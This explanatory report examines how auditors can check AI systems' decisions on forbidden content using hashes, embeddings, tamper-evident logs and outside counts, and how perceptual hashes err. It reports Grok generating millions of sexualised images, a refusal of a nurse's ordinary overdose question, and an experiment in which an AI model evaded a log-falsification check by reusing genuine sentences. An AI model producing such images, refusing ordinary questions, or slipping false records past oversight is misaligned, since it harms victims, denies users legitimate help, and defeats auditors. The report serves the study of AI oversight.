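# Auditing AI decisions on forbidden content with hashes and embeddings

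## What would an auditor have to check, and why not look at the material?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public constantly decide what those systems may produce and what users may share. Some of these decisions concern forbidden content, meaning material that the law or the company's policy bars people from making, keeping or sharing. Images of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), are the most serious example, and possessing them is a crime in most countries. Instructions for building weapons are another example.

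An auditor is an independent outsider who checks, for a regulator or the public, whether a company's decisions were sound. The auditor is often not allowed to look at forbidden content, and has to work from records that leave it out. Whether those records are good enough depends partly on the kind of decision the auditor is checking.

A generator is a model that writes text or makes images on request. If it refuses a request, the forbidden content is usually never created, and only the user's request and the model's reply exist. A classifier, a model trained to sort material into categories, may flag an upload as probably forbidden even if no reviewer has ever seen it. A matcher is much simpler. It computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded image, called a hash, and looks for it in a hash list, a database of hashes of material that reviewers have already judged forbidden.

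All of these systems can err in both directions. A generator may refuse a nurse's ordinary question about overdoses, or answer someone it should have refused. A matcher may remove a holiday photo or miss an abuse image. Users may well complain when they lose a photo, but a missed abuse image is much less likely to produce a complaint, so an auditor who relied on complaints would mostly see cases where the system blocked too much.

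### The limits on looking

In the United States the main obstacle is criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2022), which keeps the older term "child pornography", makes it a federal crime to knowingly possess such an image or to knowingly access one with intent to view it. The maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years, or twenty if the image shows a prepubescent child or one under twelve. The statute gives a defence to a person who had fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, took steps to destroy them or reported them to the police, without keeping them or letting anyone else see them. This protects someone who comes across an image by accident, but it doesn't cover an auditor who wants a sample of five hundred. The August 2026 text of the same provision, the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or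 containing child pornography*, has no exception for research or audit.

The company cannot just give the auditor the images either. Under the U.S. Code, a provider that has reported an image may disclose it only to law enforcement, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit clearinghouse for these reports, or in response to legal process. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects providers and their employees and agents from most claims and charges that arise from reporting and preserving such images. But an accuracy audit does not much resemble either activity, so it would be risky for an auditor to rely on that protection.

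Congress already allows hashes to be shared in some cases where the images cannot be. Under the U.S. Code's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements* (2021), NCMEC may give providers the hash values of reported images, but not "the actual visual depictions". This permission covers only providers, for the sole purpose of stopping the sexual exploitation of children online, so an auditor would need some other legal basis even to receive the hashes.

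The reason for these rules would remain even if the rules were rewritten. In 2006 findings reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress held that every viewing of such an image violates the victim's privacy again and repeats the abuse. Congress also found that even defendants' lawyers should not receive copies, provided the government makes reasonable arrangements for them to inspect the material. If a person facing prison is limited to inspection on those terms, an auditor can hardly expect to receive copies.

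British and EU law leave somewhat more room. In England and Wales, section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence to possess an indecent photograph of a child or a "pseudo-photograph", which includes realistic computer-made images. A person with a "legitimate reason" has a defence, but a court decides afterwards whether the reason was good enough. The EU's Directive 2011/93/EU required member states to punish possession and knowing access when a person acts "without right", which lets each state make exceptions for scientific or similar purposes. An auditor working across Europe would therefore face different rules in each country. Apart from narrow legal routes for authorised testers, neither regime reliably permits an outside auditor to look at the material.

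Privacy law restricts access to much of the material that possession law does not cover. To find false alarms, an auditor has to examine innocent uploads that the system flagged, such as photographs of other people's children in the bath, medical photographs and private messages. These are personal data, so EU and UK data protection law requires a company to have a lawful basis for sharing them and to share no more than the purpose needs. Checking for missed abuse images would intrude even more on privacy, because the auditor would have to search through everything the system let pass, nearly all of it lawful and much of it intimate.

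The more practical worry with dangerous instructions is that the audit file could leak. If it collected every case in which a generator wrongly gave working instructions for a weapon, it would be a weapons manual, and each additional person with a copy would add to the risk. Adults may lawfully read most dangerous instructions, with exceptions such as the UK's ban on possessing information useful to terrorists, which itself allows a "reasonable excuse".

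### Decisions that nobody sees

More decisions in Britain will soon rely on hashes. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out stronger rules for sites and apps in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). According to the minister's statement to Parliament that day, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the changes recommend hash matching for terrorist material and for known CSAM, including on pornographic services that carry users' uploads. They also recommend "proactive technology" to find abuse images that nobody has identified before, which calls for a classifier because a matcher can find only what is already on its list. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* gives the AI-assisted growth of CSAM as the reason for the new rules.

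These measures are a little less binding than the government's press release suggests. The release, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), describes what platforms "will have to" do. The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on providers, and Ofcom's codes recommend measures for meeting them. The November changes are also not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures start 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended codes. They follow Ofcom's decision in May, in its *Statement* (2026), to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. In September Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to put measures against such images in place.

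In its press release, the department explains that when a match occurs, the platform can remove the content "without anyone having to see it first". This is a relief for victims and for the staff who would otherwise have to look. It also means that a company may decide what to do about a user's picture without anyone, inside the company or out, reviewing it at any stage. If the company then deletes the file, an auditor can check only the record.

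### One photo and one sentence

An auditor could use four kinds of record, which preserve quite different things. A photo of a hamburger and the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" can illustrate the differences.

A cryptographic hash is a short fixed-length value that a computer calculates from the exact contents of a file. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hash of the fox sentence starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes the start to ef537f25, and the remaining 56 characters are just as different. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper that does not represent the regulator's settled policy, says that changing a single pixel of an image is expected to produce a hash with no similarity to the previous one. Saving the burger photo in another file format therefore changes its hash, even though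 the picture looks the same. But if two cryptographic hashes from a secure function match, the files are for all practical purposes identical.

A perceptual hash gives up that exactness so that similar-looking images get similar values. In Ofcom's simplified example, the computer turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The sample photo comes out as 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. A copy saved at slightly lower quality would keep nearly all of those digits, because a square's digit changes only if its brightness was close to the average. If one square's digit changed, the two hashes would differ in one of their 25 digits.

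Matching is then a question of distance. Write *PH*(*s*) for the perceptual hash of an image *s*, and *d* for the distance between two hashes, for instance the share of places in which they differ. The image matches a hash list *D* if some entry *h* in *D* satisfies

*d*(*PH*(*s*), *h*) ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the matching threshold, the greatest distance that still counts as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies and also more innocent pictures, and the provider chooses where to set it. Perceptual hashes make errors of both sorts: a false match joins images that do not look alike, and a missed match fails to join images that do.

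A perceptual hash follows the layout of light and dark across the whole image and, despite its name, holds no information about what the image depicts. Ofcom points out that two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. An image hash does not apply to the fox sentence, which has no light and dark to measure.

An embedding comes closer to meaning. It is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, by which a model represents a text or an image, so that similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

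cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In a toy version with only two numbers, the fox sentence might sit at (3, 4) and the rewording "A fast brown fox leaps over a sleepy dog" at (4, 3). Their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A sentence about mortgage rates at (4, −3) would score 0 against the original. The reworded sentence has an entirely different cryptographic hash, yet its embedding stays near. With a model that handles images, the re-saved burger would also stay near, and so in all likelihood would a fresh photo of the same burger from the other side of the table, which a perceptual hash should miss. The numbers mean something only relative to the model that made them. An auditor with a different model cannot compare like with like.

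Decision metadata is what the provider records about a decision other than the material itself: the time, the model and its version, the policy in force, the outcome, and perhaps a classifier's score or the list entry that matched. If a user uploads the re-saved burger, the provider's log gets a second line with a new time, but without a hash or an embedding, nothing connects it to the first. Metadata is the easiest of these records to read, but also the easiest to make up, because the provider writes all of it.

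Privacy law can still apply to an audit that uses one of these records instead of the photo. Ofcom notes that a hash of personal data can itself count as personal data, which affects how it can be stored and shared.

### Four questions about a decision

Suppose a matcher removes the burger photo by mistake, the user complains, and an auditor opens the provider's log. What would the auditor need to find out?

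An auditor would first have to check the record's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since the provider wrote it. Without that check, the auditor could be studying a false record, such as one in which an employee changed "removed" to "allowed" after a complaint arrived.

An employee could also delete the line, or the software could fail to write one. A log is complete if every decision within the audit's scope has an entry. A log can have integrity without being complete. For example, a log that holds only the provider's hundred best decisions, all unaltered, has perfect integrity but is worthless as a sample. Completeness is also harder to establish, because a missing entry leaves nothing to inspect, so the auditor needs an outside count to compare with the log. American law requires a provider to report apparent CSAM that it knows of, but under the U.S. Code, nothing in the reporting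 section obliges it to monitor users or scan for such material. An auditor there therefore has to find out which uploads the matcher was supposed to examine before checking whether the log covers them.

An auditor has to check whether the model named in the log produced the recorded decision from the recorded input. The log may name the latest version of a classifier when an older, cheaper one made the decision, or when a human moderator overrode the classifier. Accuracy tests apply to a particular version, so if the provider tests one model and runs another, the results don't describe the system in use. A cryptographic hash in the log identifies a file, but it does not show that the file went into the model or that the recorded answer came out.

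Finally, an auditor has to check correctness, which is whether the decision properly applied the stated policy to the actual material. Removing the burger was wrong even if the log is unaltered and complete and names the right matcher. A provider might also decide every case well but keep very poor records.

Without the material, the hardest thing to check is whether a decision was correct, and the difficulty differs by system. When a generator refuses, there may be no forbidden output to judge, only a request and somebody's estimate of what an answer would have contained. For a classifier, the auditor needs a trustworthy label for the image, which normally comes from a person who has looked at it. For a matcher, the auditor has to check both that the upload resembles the listed image and that the listed image belongs on the list. Ofcom says that where the originals are illegal to possess,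 it can be difficult or impossible to work out why a hash is on a list, or to rule out that someone added it by mistake or in bad faith. If the original files are gone, it may also be impossible to verify that the upload resembled the listed image. Keeping the originals with their hashes would help with both checks, but it adds cost and is illegal in some cases. An auditor who distrusted the provider's hash function also could not simply convert the list to a better one. As of 2022, Ofcom knew of no way to transfer a list between hash functions and expected that a new list would have to be built from scratch.

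## What can a log of cryptographic hashes prove about an AI system's refusals?

When a generator refuses a request, an auditor has little to examine except the provider's records. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a common format for these records, so that an outsider could check how a system handled requests without reading them.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its only author is Kamimura, of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, and the IETF has not adopted it. The current revision is dated 24 October 2026 and expires in April 2027. Kamimura lists no known outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a bundle of these records as evidence. The design is still specific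 enough to show how much an audit can establish with hashes.

### One entry before the decision and one after

Under the draft, the provider writes an ATTEMPT entry when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. The entry holds an identifier, the time, the name of the system, the type of input and a cryptographic hash of the prompt. The provider must not store the prompt itself, and any image the user uploads also appears only as a hash. The provider may add the model, the policy in force and a hashed identifier for the user.

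After the system handles the request, the provider writes an outcome entry that points back to the ATTEMPT. The outcome is DENY if the system refused, GENERATE if it produced something, or ERROR if it broke down. A DENY entry can include a risk category, a score and a note of whether a human reviewer took part. A GENERATE entry can include a hash of the output.

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's photo and asks an image generator to undress them. The log would record an ATTEMPT entry with two hashes, one of the prompt and one of the photo. A second later it might record a DENY entry with the category "non-consensual intimate imagery" and a score of 0.94. An auditor can read both entries without seeing the prompt or the photo.

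The main check is a piece of bookkeeping. If *A* is the number of ATTEMPT entries and *D*, *G* and *E* are the numbers of DENY, GENERATE and ERROR entries, then

*A* = *D* + *G* + *E*

and each outcome must belong to exactly one ATTEMPT, with no ATTEMPT having two. Kamimura calls this the "completeness invariant". The name is a little generous, because the rule only compares the log's entries with each other.

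### How to stop the provider editing the log

The bookkeeping would be worthless if the provider could quietly change entries afterwards. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Writing *e*ᵢ for the entry in position *i*, *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end,

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

If an employee changes the third entry from GENERATE to DENY, the third hash changes, and so does every later hash, because each depends on the one before it. An auditor who saved the last hash before the edit will see that it no longer matches the log. But an auditor with no earlier hash may miss the edit, because the provider can recompute the whole chain and hand over a consistent one.

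Few AI systems have even this much. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) grade the records of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email, on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. Level 1 is an append-only log, level 2 is a hash-chained log, and level 3 adds a digital signature that lets outsiders check the entries for themselves. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

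Kamimura's draft has someone other than the provider hold the evidence. The provider signs each entry and sends it to a transparency log, an append-only public record. The log's operator checks the signature, adds the signed statement to the end of the record and returns a receipt. Everyone with access to the record must see the same statements in the same order. The draft takes this log from *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Unlike the refusal draft, SCITT is an approved IETF standard, published in June 2026. It was written with software makers in mind, who might register a list of the components in a program.

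A receipt can be very short if the operator builds the log as a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until only one hash, the top hash, is left. With eight entries, proving that the last one is included takes three other hashes, which cover the seventh entry, the fifth and sixth, and the first four. Anyone can combine these with the entry and check that the result equals the operator's signed top hash. A log of 1,000 requests and their 1,000 outcomes has 2,000 entries, and a proof for any of them needs at most eleven hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256.

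A receipt proves to the auditor that the provider made a particular statement and can no longer take it back. Birkholz and colleagues warn that signers can register false statements or register only some of their statements.

A provider that registers its entries only once a day has most of a day to alter its log before an outsider holds any of it. Kamimura suggests registering once a day for a voluntary scheme, within minutes for a company under legal record-keeping duties, and within seconds for the most demanding uses. The auditor also has trouble confirming that each ATTEMPT came before the safety check, because the provider supplies the timestamps. Birkholz and colleagues also caution that the order of statements in a transparency log may differ from the order in which they were issued.

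### A log of 1,000 requests

An image generator that receives 1,000 requests in a day might fulfil 930, refuse 61 and fail on 9 because of errors. The table shows an accurate log of that day and four ways the log could be wrong.

| What the provider did | ATTEMPT | GENERATE | DENY | ERROR | Do the totals balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged everything correctly | 1,000 | 930 | 61 | 9 | Yes |
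| Lost one GENERATE entry | 1,000 | 929 | 61 | 9 | No, one outcome is missing |
| Removed one ATTEMPT and its GENERATE | 999 | 929 | 61 | 9 | Yes |
| Never logged 30 requests that it fulfilled | 970 | 900 | 61 | 9 | Yes |
| Logged those 30 requests as refused | 1,000 | 900 | 91 | 9 | Yes |

The auditor catches the missing GENERATE entry at once and can identify the ATTEMPT that has no matching outcome. The request may still be in progress, the system may have crashed, or someone may have deleted the entry, so the auditor can ask the provider what happened. Matching entries one by one is safer than comparing totals, because the totals would still balance in a faulty log where one request had both a DENY and a GENERATE and another had no outcome.

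Kamimura points out that removing an ATTEMPT together with its outcome leaves the totals balanced. If the provider had already registered the two entries, though, the transparency log would still hold them, and its receipts could show that they had been registered.

Neither check can detect the 30 requests that the provider never logged, because they have no ATTEMPT that could lack an outcome and no registered entry that could go missing. The false refusals are just as hard to detect, and they raise the system's apparent refusal rate from 6.1% to 9.1%.

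Kamimura concedes the problem of omission. An August revision said that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents selective logging". In October, Kamimura replaced this with the narrower claim that anyone who checks can see a registered ATTEMPT without an outcome. Handling requests that bypass logging requires an outside mechanism. Kamimura suggests attested hardware, but notes that this alone would not show that the provider logged every request. Kamimura also excludes the case in which the provider and the operator of the transparency log collude.

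A log can lose entries even if nobody tampers with it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and stores each decision in a hash chain before answering. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the chain. In a weaker version, the system answered before the database had safely saved the record. Crashes then erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still passed verification because removing the newest entries leaves a shorter, valid chain.

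Shaw noticed the losses only because the client software kept its own record of requests and responses. The same tests also produced the opposite error. The chain held 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 arrived after the client's two-second deadline. So an auditor can't assume that a recorded GENERATE means a user received an image.

An auditor could borrow Shaw's approach by sending harmless test requests and looking for them in the log. If the provider were dropping 3% of all requests at random, the chance that 100 test requests would all appear would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about one in twenty. The test would not catch a provider that dropped only embarrassing requests, because the harmless test requests would all be logged.

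### What the hash hides, and from whom

The log stores a hash of each prompt to keep harmful text out, but the hash hides a prompt only from people who cannot guess it. Anyone who suspects that a user typed "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" can hash the sentence and search the log for the result. Many prompts are short enough to guess, and if the log also contains a hashed user identifier, a correct guess links that user's requests. Kamimura lists this weakness and suggests limiting who may query the log, how often they may query it and how long the provider keeps it. These limits protect users, but they also restrict the outside inspection that the log exists to allow.

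Cryptographers usually solve this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it. The result is a commitment, a published value that fixes data without revealing it. The draft's bare hash fixes the prompt but does not reliably hide it. With a commitment, the provider would have to disclose the random value for each entry an auditor wanted to check.

If a user who complains about a refusal gives the auditor the original prompt, the auditor can hash it and find the matching log entry, provided the wording is exactly the same. The auditor cannot use the hashes to group entries by subject, because differently worded requests for the same image have unrelated hashes. The only indication of their subject is the risk category that the provider chose.

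The auditor therefore cannot tell good refusals from bad ones. If a generator refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, the log records a hash, a category such as self-harm and perhaps a high score, just as it would for a request the generator should have refused. Kamimura accepts that a DENY entry shows only that the provider claimed a refusal at a certain time.

### Would such a log have helped with Grok?

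Kamimura argues for the draft mainly by citing the Grok incident of January 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. According to the draft, Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation worked, and outsiders could not check whether Grok refused anything.

News reporting supports the number. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December, against 311,762 in the nine days before. Users had been asking it to undress women and children in real photos. The Times used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

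The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, arrived at a higher figure of about 3 million sexualised images. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group looked at a slightly longer period and included men and children. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the totals are not counts of illegal images.

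The draft's claim that the provider said its moderation had been working all along has less support. X and xAI did not respond to the reporters. Conger and colleagues quote a statement from X of the previous week, which professed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. But that statement describes a policy and doesn't claim that the moderation had been working, and X issued it after it had begun to restrict Grok.

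Regulators have not settled the matter either. The governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all started investigations by 22 January, when the Times published its article. Ofcom opened the British one, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 12 January to examine whether X properly assessed the risks and met its safety duties. The case was still open when Ofcom last updated the page on 14 October. If Ofcom finds a failure, it has to issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before making a final one.

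Kamimura is right that outsiders could not check Grok's refusals. Journalists could count the images that Grok posted publicly, but not the sexual images that users could still generate privately on its separate app and website. Refusals left nothing to count in any of these places.

If xAI had kept the proposed log, balanced totals would not have been reassuring, because the rule also holds for a system that refuses nothing. For example, one thousand ATTEMPT entries balance one thousand GENERATE entries. The share of DENY entries would have been more useful. If xAI had logged honestly and the log showed requests multiplying in early January while the share of refusals collapsed, a regulator would have had a good reason to ask why.

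Processing speed would probably not have prevented such a log from being kept. Grok's public images averaged about six a second over the nine days, while Shaw's system, running on a single laptop, handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. The comparison is rough because it leaves out refusals, private use and busy hours, and because Kamimura's format needs two entries per request.

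### Why signatures cannot show that nothing is missing

The 30 unlogged requests in the invented log are an example of a general problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., October 2026) proves that no amount of signing or hash chaining can solve it. The paper is about agents, but the proof applies equally well to refusals.

In their model, a company writes and signs its own log. It may leave out things its system did, but it never invents any. Independent parties, such as the operator of a mail gateway, accurately record everything they handle. The auditor applies a fixed rule that labels a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if every claim it labels supported is true and every claim it labels contradicted is false.

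A company's log alone cannot prove that a system refused every request in March to undress a real person. The log would contain the same entries if the system had refused them all or if it had also fulfilled one request that the company never logged. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which happened, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" rather than "supported" or "contradicted". Signatures, hash chains and receipts do not change this, because the missing request leaves no mark on the entries they protect.

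The assumption that the company never invents entries favors the company, because without it even more possible histories would fit the same log. A better objection is that the proof requires certainty, which real auditors rarely have. Financial auditors work from samples and tolerate small errors, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider this practice. An auditor might reasonably conclude that a log was probably complete after interviewing staff or inspecting the software, but that conclusion would rely on evidence from outside the log.

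Disproving a claim is much easier. One authenticated case in which the system undressed a real person in a photo would refute the claim about March, however many other records were missing. If the log holds only hashes, someone would have to supply the prompt or the image to show what the case was about. The person in the photo might be able to do that.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their argument with a hypothetical firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The auditor can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong, but not who sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

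*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for registering AI agents' records on a blockchain, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The system guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it.

### A test with a second writer

As evidence, Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and passes messages between the agent's model and its tools. The harness usually writes the only record of what happened. In the experiment, the log that the harness kept about itself exposed none of 28 false records, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

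Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified every time. The researchers also kept a ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, outside the harness's control. Comparing the records with this ledger revealed all 28 falsehoods, because omitted text appeared only in the ledger and fabricated text only in the records.

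Zhao and colleagues report this accurately, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A hash chain computed over a false entry will always verify, so the score had to be zero. Dai and colleagues call the test the easiest of the five they set for the ledger, because they knew in advance what was false.

Their harder, more informative tests used 84 new runs, with the rules for comparison fixed beforehand, and detected 64 of 66 planted alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for fabrications raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions flagged 15 records that turned out to have real gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model tries to use several tools at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies rejected for this or one other reason were unintentionally left out of the records of 19 of its 28 runs, though each record looked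 complete.

The method has produced false alarms and missed false text. In an earlier set of runs, Dai and colleagues wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions they had named in advance. They reduced this to one only by adding exemptions after reading the records. When they gave an AI model the rules and asked it to get false text past the check, it succeeded all 35 times that it reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but caused two false alarms among 21 clean records from one harness.

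The outside ledger held the full text of every message, which would be a further problem for an auditor of forbidden content. Hashes could replace some of that text. The company that supplied the model had its own copies of 708 calls, and they matched the ledger byte for byte, so comparing cryptographic hashes of the two sets would have given the same result. Hashes would be harder to use for comparing the ledger with the harness's record. The researchers had to split each record into pieces and allow for text that the harness legitimately adds, and two parties who exchanged only hashes would have to agree beforehand on how to do both.

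It also matters who writes the second log. In these tests, the harness, the ledger and the model belonged to different parties or ran under separate controls. But one company both made Grok and owned the network where it posted. A second log inside the same company would protect against software faults, but much less against management deciding to leave something out.

### Counts that somebody else keeps

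An independent record can be a single number. Some platforms publish how many reports of apparent CSAM they sent to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, and NCMEC publishes how many it received from each. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) compares the two counts using only public figures.

| Platform | Year | Reports the platform says it sent | Reports NCMEC says it received |
|---|---|---|---|
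| Google, including YouTube | 2022 | 2,174,319 | 2,174,548 |
| Reddit | 2022 | 52,592 | 52,592 |
| Snap | 2022 | 550,755 | 551,086 |
| Pinterest | 2021 | 2,684 | 2,283 |
| Pinterest | 2022 | 32,964 | 34,310 |

Google, Reddit and Snap pass, but Pinterest fails. It claimed 401 more reports than NCMEC received in 2021 and 1,346 fewer in 2022. The study's author attributes the mismatch to Pinterest because NCMEC's figures agree with the other companies' figures, but acknowledges that the numbers alone cannot show which side miscounted.

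Most of the 16 platforms in the study could not be included in the comparison because only five, counting Google and YouTube separately, published a count of reports. The author could check three others, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, only against their own earlier disclosures, and all three failed. In one pair of successive files from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, 113 of 2,633 figures for the same past periods had changed.

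A match between the two counts is good evidence that a platform sent the reports it says it sent. It is not evidence that the platform found or reported everything it should have, because any image the platform missed is absent from both counts. The counts also don't show whether the reports were justified or how many different images they concerned. Meta found that 90% of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was identical or visually similar to previously reported material.

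The EU's Digital Services Act provides another pair of figures to compare, because online platforms publish summaries of their moderation and also send a statement of reasons for each decision to a public database. In a 2024 study, Trujillo and colleagues found significant differences between the two. As with NCMEC, a mismatch shows that there is an error. Agreement is weaker evidence than it is with NCMEC, because the platform supplies both sets of figures.

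Nobody outside the company receives a report when a generator refuses a request, so refusals have no equivalent of NCMEC's count. The closest equivalent in the Grok case was a tally of public posts that the Times obtained from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. If xAI had kept a refusal log and it had listed far fewer than 4.4 million images for those nine days, an auditor would have known that entries were missing. There was no outside tally of the requests that Grok refused or the images it made in private.

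## How often do perceptual hashes match the wrong image or miss the right one?

Perceptual hashes let a matcher recognise altered copies that cryptographic hashes would miss, but they sometimes match the wrong picture. An auditor reading a match log needs to know how often its entries are wrong and how many copies the matcher missed. People can cause false matches on purpose, but ordinary, unaltered photographs also produce them.

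### Three functions that providers use

In practice, perceptual matching normalises the image, extracts features and measures the distance between hashes, as in Ofcom's simplified example. The hash functions in use differ mainly in which features they extract and how many bits their hashes contain.

| Function | Developer | Features it extracts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft and Dartmouth College, 2009 | Edges in each square of the image | 1,152 bits |
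| PDQ | Meta, released in 2019 | Waves of light and dark that add up to the image | 256 bits |
| NeuralHash | Apple, 2021 | Patterns learned by a neural network | 96 bits |

PhotoDNA is the most widely used tool for finding known CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Microsoft licenses it to approved organisations and has never published the exact algorithm. Meta published PDQ under an open licence. PDQ gives each image a quality score, which flags nearly featureless pictures because they are more likely to match unrelated images. Apple built NeuralHash to check photos being uploaded to iCloud. Apple dropped the plan after heavy criticism, but the function is still on its devices, and the company has not said what it is for.

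Keeping a hash function secret makes it harder to attack, but as Ofcom points out, public scrutiny could help reduce the errors it makes when no one is attacking it. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested PDQ and NeuralHash on about a million photos from Flickr. They had to leave out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it.

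McKeown and Buchanan compared each photo with 50 others chosen at random. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. PDQ hashes differed in 50.0% of bits on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, against 3.1 for coin tosses. NeuralHash averaged 49.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, against 5.1 for coin tosses. They concluded that both functions would produce few false matches by chance, and that PDQ was particularly strong.

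A good average doesn't rule out rare errors. The closest two PDQ hashes in the 50 million comparisons differed in only 10 of their 256 bits, which would almost never happen if the bits were random. Those two photos may have looked alike. Pictures that share a layout are the most likely to cause false matches, and a random sample of holiday photos contains few of them.

### A test on celebrity faces

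Portraits are more alike in layout than most pictures are. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on six sets of 202,599 photographs each: one of celebrities, one without people, and four made by blurring the celebrity photographs in different ways.

The researchers looked for matches within each set, where 202,599 images make about 20.5 billion pairs. They then judged whether the matching images looked alike, and decided unclear cases in the hash function's favor. The celebrity set contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, which a good function should match, so they could count missed matches as well.

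Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it uses, so the researchers tried two that earlier research had recommended, one stricter than the other. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes as matches.

| Function and setting, unblurred faces | False matches | Images hashed before the first one | Correct matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | 12 | about 70,000 | 1,559 | 64.7% |
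| PhotoDNA, stricter | 1 | about 131,000 | 3,506 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, looser | 32 | about 25,000 | 3,800 | 17.8% |

Neither function produced any false matches among the photographs without people. Blurring increased NeuralHash's false matches, with 270 in the most heavily blurred set. A newer version of NeuralHash again produced 12 false matches among unblurred faces.

The missed-match percentages in the table come from the paper and differ slightly from what its counts imply. For example, 1,559 correct matches out of 4,629 would leave 66.3% missed, but the paper reports 64.7%.

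A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a missed match. The near-duplicates included identical images and copies with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. A hash list exists to find copies, and few people would consider it an error if a matcher failed to link two different photographs. Ofcom says that perceptual hashes are generally very good at recognising pictures after everyday handling, such as a change of file format. Steinebach tested PhotoDNA under normal conditions and measured how well it withstood such standard operations. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that earlier studies, including Steinebach's, found fewer than 1% missed matches and no false matches at settings like their own.

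The two results on missed matches are less contradictory than they seem, because the tests used different kinds of pairs. The 24.1% probably overstates how often PhotoDNA misses a plain re-saved copy. NeuralHash's 64.7% is probably too high as well, because Apple's design, according to the researchers, also accepted hashes that were close but not identical. This would have caught more copies and let in more false matches.

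The false matches are harder to explain, because Steinebach's work suggested there would be none at either PhotoDNA setting and there were 32 at the looser one.

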